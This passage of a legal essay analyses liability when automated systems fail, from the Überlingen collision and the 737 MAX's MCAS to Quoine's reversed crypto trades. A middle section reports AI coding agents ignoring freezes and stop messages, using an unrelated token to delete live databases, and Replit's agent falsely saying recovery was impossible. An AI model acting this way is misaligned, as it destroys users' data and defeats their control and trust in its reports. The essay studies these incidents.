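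The BFU found that international and national rules, the manufacturer's guide and the airlines' manuals were incomplete and in places contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, allowed pilots to depart from right-of-way rules to follow a TCAS command but did not make clear that they had to follow it. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A volume of technical specifications contained a clearer note about manoeuvring against a TCAS command. ICAO had no procedure for pilots who received a TCAS command that contradicted a controller's instruction.

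The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying air traffic control and keeping a visual lookout as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, though elsewhere it instructed pilots to follow a resolution advisory without delay. The Boeing's operator based its training on a clear circular from the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The two crews had therefore learned different priorities for a system that works only if both obey it.

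In the BFU's view, TCAS allows pilots only one procedure, which is to follow its command at once and then tell the controller. Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow the command even when a controller orders otherwise, and ICAO's procedures now require this. The recommendation makes an exception when following the command would be too dangerous. In discussing the German rules, the BFU wrote that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but the pilot has no better information to base it on than TCAS provides.

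The Tupolev crew still made a mistake. They should have realised that the other aircraft had very likely received the opposite command, and their copilot twice drew attention to the conflict. But they had 36 seconds, it was night, and the controller had given his order first and then repeated it. Skyguide could hardly call their obedience to its own controller a superseding cause. The makers of TCAS had a better argument, since the crew had flown against their product's command. But that argument fails if the crew did so because the makers' instructions were unclear, since clear instructions are meant to prevent that mistake.

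The lesson of Überlingen is that two sources of command need a fixed order of priority, and everyone who gives or follows the commands must know it. Otherwise, a person who intervenes sensibly can make a working safety system dangerous. The controller's order was reasonable because he did not know what TCAS was doing.

### Three courts, three sets of defendants

The controller was working alone at two desks because his colleague had gone to rest. Skyguide's management had tolerated this practice for years. Maintenance work on the radar system had switched off the visual alert that warns of aircraft getting too close, and nobody had told him. The alert would have appeared two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for a simple instruction to keep the aircraft apart. The main telephone lines were also down, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict developing more than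 two minutes before the collision could not get through to him.

These failings gave courts plenty of possible defendants.

| Court | Who brought the case | Who was held responsible | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Konstanz, Germany, 2006 | Bashkirian Airlines | Germany | The state never validly transferred its duty to control the airspace |
| Bülach, Switzerland, 2007 | Prosecutors | Three Skyguide managers and the leader of the maintenance project | Criminal negligence |
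| Barcelona, 2010, and Spain's Supreme Court, 2015 | Relatives of 30 victims | Honeywell and ACSS, makers of TCAS | Inadequate instructions for pilots |

In Konstanz, the airline sued Germany for its own losses and for what it might have to pay others. According to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006), the court held that Germany had breached its constitution, because the task of securing its airspace had "never been effectively transferred to Switzerland". Business Recorder quotes the resulting conclusion that "Germany cannot say that it should be Skyguide's liability". *State Responsibility over Safety and Security on Air Navigation of Civil Aviation* (Simatupang, 2016) explains that the court ordered Germany to cover the claims against the airline but did not set the amount. Germany appealed, and the two sides later settled without a ruling from a higher court.

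The German state had a duty that it could not delegate, much as some companies remain liable for work they give to an independent contractor, so the Konstanz court did not need to find that any German official had been careless that night. When the court ruled, DHL and 19 insurance companies were already seeking €36 million from Germany, and Skyguide's insurer was suing Bashkirian for €2.5 million.

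Swiss prosecutors had to prove negligence by particular people, and they charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter and negligent disruption of public transport. The controller was not among them, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed him in 2004. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) records that the judge gave the three managers one-year suspended prison sentences and the project leader a suspended fine of 13,500 francs. He acquitted the other four, including the colleague on his break, partly because controllers commonly worked alone in light traffic. Accepted practice is a much better excuse for an employee who followed it than for managers who could have ended it. Prosecutors did not charge Skyguide's then chief executive, reasoning that he had not known of the circumstances and was not directly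 responsible.

The families first sued the manufacturers in the United States, but in 2005 a federal court in New Jersey sent them to Spain because it considered Spain the better place for the case. An international convention then required the Spanish judges to apply American law, using the law of each manufacturer's home state.

The families alleged that TCAS should have reversed its commands, that the makers had known of a software defect since 1995, and that the pilots' guide did not make clear that TCAS had priority. The makers argued that the system worked perfectly and that the guide was clear enough. Hernández Rodríguez (2012) reports in *Accidentes aéreos y forum non conveniens* that the Barcelona court found only the allegation about the guide proved.

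In *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015), Spain's Supreme Court largely explained the result by what the manufacturers could control. They were not liable for the design, because aviation authorities had approved it and the manufacturers could not change it without permission, but they were liable for inadequate instructions. The court also held that when a product exists to prevent harm that begins with someone else's mistake, and a defect stops it from doing so, the harm is legally attributable to the manufacturer. This is close to section 449 of the Restatement (Second), since TCAS exists partly to prevent collisions that begin with a controller's error.

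The judges nevertheless treated the serious failings of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, as another cause, and the effect on damages depended on where each manufacturer was based. ACSS was in Arizona, a state with several liability, so the court halved its damages. Honeywell lost over the same instructions but got no such reduction, because it was in New Jersey, whose law did not divide responsibility with someone outside the lawsuit.

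The three outcomes are consistent because each court could judge only the parties before it and each applied a different duty: a state's duty to keep its airspace safe, an employee's duty under criminal law, and a manufacturer's duty to instruct users. No court divided the whole loss among Germany, Skyguide, the manufacturers and the airline. The people who made the last decisions in the air and on the ground had all died before any of these courts ruled. Skyguide had settled with victims' families in 2003 and 2004.

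### Software that acted again

The pilots at Überlingen always had full control of their aircraft, whereas the automation in the 737 MAX could move part of the tail and kept doing so after the pilots countered it.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface on the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

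A pilot could temporarily override MCAS with a thumb switch on the control column that moved the stabiliser the other way. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again, for up to about nine seconds. If the pilot had not fully undone the previous movement, the next one started with the nose trimmed further down. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also interrupted automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because pilots might well be pulling back in the situations it had designed MCAS for.

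Two switches between the pilots could stop MCAS permanently by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser motor. On the previous generation of 737s, one switch cut off the automation and left the thumb switches working, but on the MAX either switch cut off both. The crew then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes very hard at high speed when the aircraft is badly out of trim.

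On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, a wrongly calibrated sensor had triggered MCAS more than twenty times. The captain had to keep countering it, then gave control to the first officer without telling him how much he had been correcting. The first officer corrected less, and the aircraft dived.

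### The Ethiopian crew and the cut-out switches

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines that a faulty sensor could repeatedly push the nose down, and that crews should respond with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cut-out switches. Neither the Boeing bulletin nor the FAA's emergency directive used the name MCAS.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds. When the crew raised the flaps, the MCAS software pushed the nose down. The captain partly corrected it, and about five seconds later the software acted again. Roughly half a minute after MCAS first acted, the first officer called for the cut-out switches and the captain agreed. The next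 MCAS command had no effect.

The cut-out had stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser too far towards nose-down. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was accelerating past its speed limit. The first officer tried the manual wheel and said it was not working. The crew evidently then restored the electrical power, because about two and a half minutes after the cut-out the flight recorder shows the stabiliser moving briefly and slightly in response to a thumb switch. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people aboard.

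### Pilot error or a foreseeable response

Critics of the Ethiopian crew have solid evidence. The runaway stabiliser procedure was already part of 737 training, and the warnings after Lion Air explained when to use it. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cut-out switches and reached Jakarta. The Ethiopian crew did not reduce power, and the speed made the trim wheel harder to turn. In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed repeated MCAS commands caused by false sensor readings. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance and the airline's preparation of its pilots. The French accident bureau, the BEA, made a similar criticism.

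The crew's defenders reply by pointing to Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The NTSB itself had found in 2019 that Boeing tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS movement without simulating the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots did not face the shaking column, conflicting instruments and other alerts that both crews faced. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and opposed compulsory simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737.

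The warnings after Lion Air weaken the complaint about secrecy in the Ethiopian case, though a bulletin is a poor substitute for practice. The pilots recognised the right switches within about half a minute. Their worst mistake was probably leaving the power high. They restored the electricity, which looks reckless in hindsight, when they could not move the stabiliser by hand and were still struggling to keep the nose up. Like the master in *The Oropesa*, they were choosing between dangerous options in an emergency that somebody else had created, and a court would be unlikely to treat such a choice as a superseding cause.

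The criticism could still have affected who finally paid. In Illinois, a defendant with at least a quarter of the fault is normally jointly and severally liable, meaning that it can be made to pay the whole amount. If Illinois law had governed damages and a jury had put 70 per cent of the fault on Boeing and 30 per cent on the airline, the families could normally have recovered everything from Boeing. Boeing could then have sought a contribution from the airline.

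For liability, an override should count in the developer's favour only while it lasts. A pilot who presses the switch has not taken over if the software will act again five seconds later, and a pilot who then fails to press it in time has failed to keep up with the software. Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high-angle event. Boeing also limited the software's force so that a pilot could always overcome it by pulling on the column.

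### What Boeing accepted in 2021

In a November 2021 filing with the federal court in Chicago, Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages to the families of those who died on Flight 302. It admitted that the aircraft had been unsafe and agreed not to blame anyone else. In return, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. The agreement covered nearly all the families suing, and it let relatives from outside the United States pursue compensation in Illinois.

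The agreement left the value of each claim to negotiation or a jury. The first verdict came in November 2025, when a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. The jurors did not have to consider the pilots' conduct, because Boeing's responsibility was no longer in dispute.

Boeing's concession also meant that the jury would not decide whether the company had been reckless enough to deserve punishment, or how much of the fault was the airline's. Prosecutors charged one person over MCAS, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, accusing him of deceiving the FAA about it. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

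## Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw: stopping a software agent too late

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took about half a minute to reach for the right switches. A software agent can delete a company's data in less time, often before anyone knows it has started. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026, a personal assistant called OpenClaw kept deleting its user's email after she told it to stop. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the stored data of PocketOS, a small company, in nine seconds. Nobody was hurt, and the people who lost data had chosen to use the agents, so the law treats their losses quite differently from losses in a crash.

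### Replit: a freeze typed into the chat

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's AI agent. Replit supplied the agent, the database and the hosting. By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything, and SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran a command that alters the database, and the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies disappeared.

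Lemkin tried to stop the agent before the deletion by ordering a freeze, but this failed because the freeze was only a text instruction. According to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and the app used one database for testing and live records, so a mistake in testing destroyed real data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked, as his posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) show. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", promised a refund and began separating test databases from live ones.

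### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, describes that weekend in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion command to Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the live database. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the account.

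Nobody had a realistic chance to interrupt, because the agent did not announce the deletion and Railway did not ask for confirmation. The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He alerted Railway within ten minutes, loaded the old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect their cars.

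On Sunday, Crane reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, so for more than 30 hours Crane had treated a temporary loss as permanent.

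### OpenClaw: three minutes of stop messages

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone. After it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, she connected her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

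The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary to make room for more text. Yue said her instruction was lost in the process. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to loop until all the old mail was gone.

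She ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by then. Its commands referred to trashing the messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered most of it.

### Why a halt is not an undo

Halting an agent prevents its next step, but it does not reverse the steps the agent has finished and may not stop those it has passed to someone else. When an agent sends a command to another company's service, that service carries it out on its own machines. If Crane had closed Cursor one second after it contacted Railway, Railway would still have deleted the volume. If an agent has given a mailing service 500 messages to send overnight, all 500 stay in the queue after the agent is closed, and someone has to cancel them there. People may also rely on what the agent has already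 sent them, as the organisers did with the Davos sponsorship that Yao (2026) describes in *Acting with AI*.

Even a user who stops an agent quickly may save little. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. If it deleted them at an even pace, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,600 files.

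Recovery then depends on a copy that the agent could not reach. Railway stored PocketOS's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so one command deleted both. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier in November 2026, when Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

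Restoring an old copy can create new errors, because other systems have changed since it was made. After Crane loaded the three-month-old database, his newest customers no longer had accounts with PocketOS, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Stopping midway can itself cause the damage, as it did in the boiler firm's migration. Copies may also expire. Replit offers 7 or 28 days of history for a live database, depending on the customer's plan (*Data recovery*), so a deletion that nobody notices in that time can become permanent.

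### Telling the agent to stop and taking away its access

A typed "stop" is more text for the model to process. The software may not pass it on until the current run of commands ends, compaction may remove it, or the model may fail to follow it. If the user instead revokes access by cancelling the token, changing the password or killing the program, the next command fails whatever text the model generates. Yue tried to halt the agent with messages, but it stopped when she killed the processes.

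Crane cites a similar failure at Cursor in December 2025. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug in the feature meant to restrain the agent.

A rule written in advance has the same weakness as a stop message. PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke them without exceeding its access. A court can usually learn more from the agent's access than from the rules about what each party could have prevented. The rules still matter because they show that PocketOS had not approved the deletion.

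According to 3DTested, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, her longer messages may have failed because they contained extra words. That would be a poor excuse for the control's designer, since people watching their files disappear do not choose their words carefully, and section 447 of the Restatement (Second) allows for that sort of reaction. A developer that lets users control an agent by chat can hardly blame a user for failing to interrupt it when she sent three clear orders through that chat.

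### When the victim chose the agent

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that liability rules must account for how much control a victim had, because some victims deploy the AI system themselves while others do not know it is there. Lemkin, Crane and Yue all chose their agents and gave them access. Under comparative fault, a jury could reduce their damages if it found they had done so carelessly.

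The most awkward evidence against Lemkin is his own post about returning to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". The factory owners in *Schering* lost their case after they kept a production line running with a safety device they knew was faulty. But Lemkin knew only that the agent changed code when it should not, and did not know that his test and live records shared a database. *Borealis* suggests that knowing about one fault does not amount to knowing about the danger, so his share of the blame should be modest.

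Yue was more careful than most users. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had tried the agent on unimportant mail first and had deleted all the instructions to be proactive that she could find. Her test could not reveal a fault that appeared only in a large inbox, though someone with her expertise might have been expected to know about compaction.

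PocketOS is harder to judge because four parties contributed. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permission. PocketOS had left the token in a file the agent could read, and it had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane replies that the page for creating tokens gave no warning and that nobody could restrict what a token did. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, Railway's design was partly at fault.

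Railway has a bigger problem, because anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. The company therefore recognised that customers delete things by mistake, but left automated commands without the same protection. It could not easily call the agent's mistake a superseding cause, because the delay exists to prevent harm from such mistakes.

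Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and by April 2026 it knew that one of its restrictions had failed. Anthropic supplied a model that broke a rule in its instructions, and neither PocketOS nor Railway could correct that flaw. But Anthropic did not choose which files the agent could open or whether it needed approval to run a command. Railway probably bears the largest share of the responsibility, because a delay it already used elsewhere would have made everyone else's mistakes reversible. Cursor would come next, then PocketOS, then Anthropic.

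Yao would require an agent to describe any high-risk action and get the user's approval before taking it. A user who knowingly turned off this approval step after a specific warning would bear more of the fault, but PocketOS never had that choice.

Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours. Anyone can restore the volume during that time, so it is close to a safe state. If Railway sends its next customer a clear notice and the customer lets the two days pass, the customer will look more like the captain of the *Exxon Houston*, who had time to check his position and did not.

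### The duty to limit the loss

Comparative fault mostly concerns what the victim did before the harm. Afterwards, the victim must take reasonable steps to limit the loss and traditionally cannot recover any loss those steps would have avoided. Courts are lenient about decisions made under pressure. In *Banco de Portugal v Waterlow* (1932), a printer had delivered genuine-looking banknotes to a fraudster, and the bank exchanged both good and bad notes to preserve public confidence. The House of Lords held the printer liable for the cost and refused to let it criticize the bank's response to a crisis the printer had caused.

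A victim can also recover the cost of reasonable efforts that turn out to be unnecessary. The Saturday Crane spent rebuilding bookings would therefore count, even though Railway restored the data the next day. He could not claim for the data itself, because he got it back.

Lemkin limited his loss by ignoring the agent. If he had believed it and spent weeks rebuilding the database by hand, Replit probably could not have defended itself by pointing to its quick-start guide, which, as The Stack notes, explained that a rollback includes database changes. The false information came from Replit's own product. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), holding the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares even though another page of its website had the right answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check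 one part of the site against another.

### Financial loss and contract limits

Negligence law protects people and their property much better than it protects their income. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut the power cable to a foundry in Birmingham. The foundry recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, but nothing for the four batches it could not make during the outage. American courts have a similar rule against recovering purely financial losses, with exceptions that vary by state.

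Deleted data is hard to classify as either. A wrecked server is damaged property, but an agent usually leaves the server intact, and courts have disagreed about whether the data on it is also property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a database is not a tangible thing that someone can possess. A claimant such as PocketOS would argue that the agent destroyed its property, and a defendant would reply that the claimant had only lost business.

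The rental firms would find it even harder to recover their losses. They had no contract with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, and they lost only bookings and working time. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income during a huge gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. The rental firms' best claim would be against PocketOS, and it would depend on what PocketOS's contracts promised.

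When a customer does have a contract with the responsible firm, the contract often limits the claim. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, quotes terms in which Replit provides its services "as is" and caps its liability at $100 or the customer's recent fees, whichever is greater. Terms dated August 2026, too late to govern Lemkin's loss, also exclude direct and indirect damages and send disputes to individual arbitration.

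Suppose a booking company loses $100,000 after an agent deletes its database, and could have avoided $20,000 of that by restoring a backup sooner. Suppose also that a jury would assign 45 per cent of the fault to the host, 25 per cent to the tool maker, 5 per cent to the model developer and 25 per cent to the company. The company pays the host $200 a month and the tool maker $50, and each contract caps liability at six months' fees.

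| Rules that apply | What the company can collect |
| --- | --- |
| Comparative fault only | $75,000 |
| Comparative fault, without the avoidable loss | $60,000 |
| No negligence claim for financial loss; contract claims up to the caps | $1,500: $1,200 from the host and $300 from the tool maker |

In the last row, the division of fault makes no difference. Disputing who caused the deletion is worthwhile only if the company can get past the caps.

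Contractual limits on liability sometimes fail. California law does not let a company exclude liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and English courts can strike out unreasonable limits in a business's standard terms. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error made a council overestimate its population and set a local tax too low, which cost it about £1.3 million. The supplier had £50 million of insurance, but its contract capped its liability at £100,000, and the courts refused to enforce the cap. Yue would have had a weaker case, because OpenClaw is free, open-source software, which normally comes with no warranty, and trashed email is seldom worth a lawsuit.

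### What an interaction log can prove

Yao treats the interaction log, the time-stamped record of instructions and actions, as the main evidence in such disputes. A court would first look for a goal set by a person and a chain of steps linking that goal to the harmful act. It would then check whether the agent's permissions covered the act, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, such as making an irreversible change, without confirmation.

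The PocketOS log should show a routine test task, a failed credential and a deletion meant to fix the credential problem. The deletion was therefore an unapproved step in an approved task. Yao would not automatically hold a user responsible for it and would examine the firms that had left the agent so free to act. Whether the agent had permission is unclear, because the written rules forbade the command but the token allowed it.

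Logs are most useful for establishing timing. Yue's screenshots date her messages to the minute, but a full log could show when the software received each message, when the model next processed one, and how many emails it deleted in between. Any email it trashed before 6:01 was lost because compaction had removed her instruction. Later losses happened both for that reason and because her orders to stop had no effect. If different firms had built the compaction feature and the chat connection, a court could use the logged times to divide the loss between them.

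The record has to include the text the model had at each step. Yue's phone still displayed her original instruction after compaction had removed it from the model's working text. Someone reading only the chat would conclude that the agent had ignored an instruction it still had, when the fault was more likely in how the software summarized the conversation.

An agent's explanation of its own conduct is much weaker evidence. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession, and Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model generates such text after the act, in response to an accusing question, and the text may not reflect what led to the act. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback in the same conversation.

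The agent also wrote that the database had already appeared empty before it ran its command, according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. If so, an earlier event might have erased the data, and the agent's command might not have been a factual cause of the loss. Masad accepted that the agent had deleted the data, but only the database's own records could establish which command did it. In the PocketOS case, Cursor's log could show when the agent sent the deletion command, while Railway's would show when the deletion took effect and whether anyone could still reverse it.

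No log can show whether Crane would have read a confirmation message and refused, or clicked through it as people do with dozens of others. A jury would have to infer the answer from his habits and from how clear the message would have been.

The firms that keep the logs are likely to be defendants. Yao proposes that if logs are missing or selective, courts should be able to assume the worst about whoever controlled them. American federal courts are more cautious. When a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, a judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. That rule doesn't cover records a firm never made, so a tool maker that logs little may be safer in court than one that logs everything and loses some of it.

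## Quoine and Citigroup: cancelling automated trades

The party that gained from a trade may object to its cancellation. Nobody objected when Railway restored PocketOS's database, because nobody had gained from the deletion. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, reversed thirteen trades that automated programs had made overnight at about 250 times the market price. B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued Quoine for reversing them and won.

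### Thirteen trades around midnight

Quoine also traded on its own exchange as a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell so that other customers can always trade. It made about 98 per cent of the market-making trades there, using software called the Quoter Program, which placed orders based on prices from other exchanges. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how this went wrong.

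On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. No error message appeared, because error messages were turned off. Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining orders.

Two of those customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether from Quoine. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software used the few remaining orders to value their positions and calculated that the two might be unable to repay. It then bought ether for them at the best price on the exchange.

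That price came from B2C2. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written trading software that set its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. The software needed a starting price even when there were no orders to read, so he had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. Normally nobody took B2C2's fallback offers because other sellers charged far less. That night the two customers' accounts paid 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether worth about 12.4 bitcoin. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange did not check whether a customer could cover such a purchase.

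At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine's support team about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked them to call urgently. Quoine cancelled the trades that day, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, and moved the coins back.

### Why the reversal was a breach

Quoine told customers in its terms that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". In 2019 the trial judge held that Quoine had broken this term, and in February 2020 the appeal judges agreed. Quoine argued that the clause bound only its customers, but nothing in the wording exempted the exchange.

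Quoine also relied on a risk page it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades, which warned that it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". The judges held that Quoine could not change the contract by posting what looked like a summary of risks without telling anyone that it contained a new term. They added that the warning would not have covered these trades anyway, because B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price Boonen had programmed. They were unwilling to let an exchange review other people's bargains and cancel the ones it found unreasonable.

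The same terms would probably have protected Quoine if it had acted a few hours earlier, because they excluded liability for "any delay in order filling or failure to deliver or perform". If an employee had noticed the thin order book at 11 p.m. and suspended trading, B2C2 would have had little to sue over, since Quoine's promise not to undo trades did not stop it from halting them.

An exchange that wants the power to reverse trades therefore has to write that power into its rules beforehand. American stock exchanges have done so, and after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 they cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent above or below those just before the fall.

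Quoine was an unsympathetic defendant because its own oversight had caused the problem, and by reversing the trades it had used B2C2's profit to fix its mistake. The appeal judges said the faulty system was like Quoine telling its customers Pulsar and Tomita something false. That might give the two customers a claim against Quoine, but it was no reason to undo their contracts with B2C2, which had no part in the falsehood.

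The trial judge did not order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had by then risen so much that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left B2C2 to claim damages instead, with the amount to be decided later.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's most serious defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other actually knows about the mistake. If the other party didn't know but ought to have, a court can still set the contract aside if that party behaved unconscionably. These rules are meant for people who know they are making a contract, but nobody at B2C2 or Pulsar knew about the trades until they were over.

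Four of the five appeal judges resolved this by looking at Boonen, who wrote the software. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its behaviour reflected what he had decided in advance. The judges asked whether he had written it knowing, or in circumstances where he ought to have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

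The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen had first set the fallback at a very high number, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had never considered customers who traded with borrowed coins. The trial judge considered the price opportunistic but not sinister. Boonen's email did not help Quoine, because it showed only what he thought after the trades. The majority also reasoned that if Boonen had planned to exploit a breakdown, he would probably not have reported one.

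The majority doubted that there was a relevant mistake. The customers' orders were to buy at the best available price, and the exchange's software had done that. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange was working properly.

What a programmer knows is relevant up to the moment the contract is made. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that a fault was emptying the order book, and had left his software running to profit from it, the judges would have taken that into account. A trader who fails to interrupt a program in this way can therefore lose the right to keep the profits, even though negligence law might not have required the trader to do anything.

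Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen's email showed the answer, since he had recognised a breakdown as soon as he looked. Mance objected that the majority's test ignored the state of the market when the trades happened, which is usually central to deciding whether someone knew of a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same trades.

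Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But he would have allowed the reversal partly because nobody claimed that it harmed anyone who had since relied on the trades, and software can quickly make further trades that bring in such people. Before Quoine acted, B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that those sales should prevent the reversal, but similar sales might do so in another case.

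The majority's test will be harder to apply to AI agents built on language models, because no programmer chooses the price the agent offers. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own". A court could look instead at what the person running the agent knew, since the majority mentioned that person too. Mance's question is easier to apply to these agents because it depends on the circumstances of the deal, so a court need not examine how anyone wrote the software.

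### Fourteen minutes at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets, cancelled a mistaken order that the firm had placed. Citigroup was entitled to do this, but by then its software had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, reconstructed the morning's events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

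The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. They typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created an order for $444 billion. Several fields on the screen showed the order's true value, but the trader checked only one field, which was using a price of minus one because a data feed had failed. It displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked right.

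At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override. A second window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
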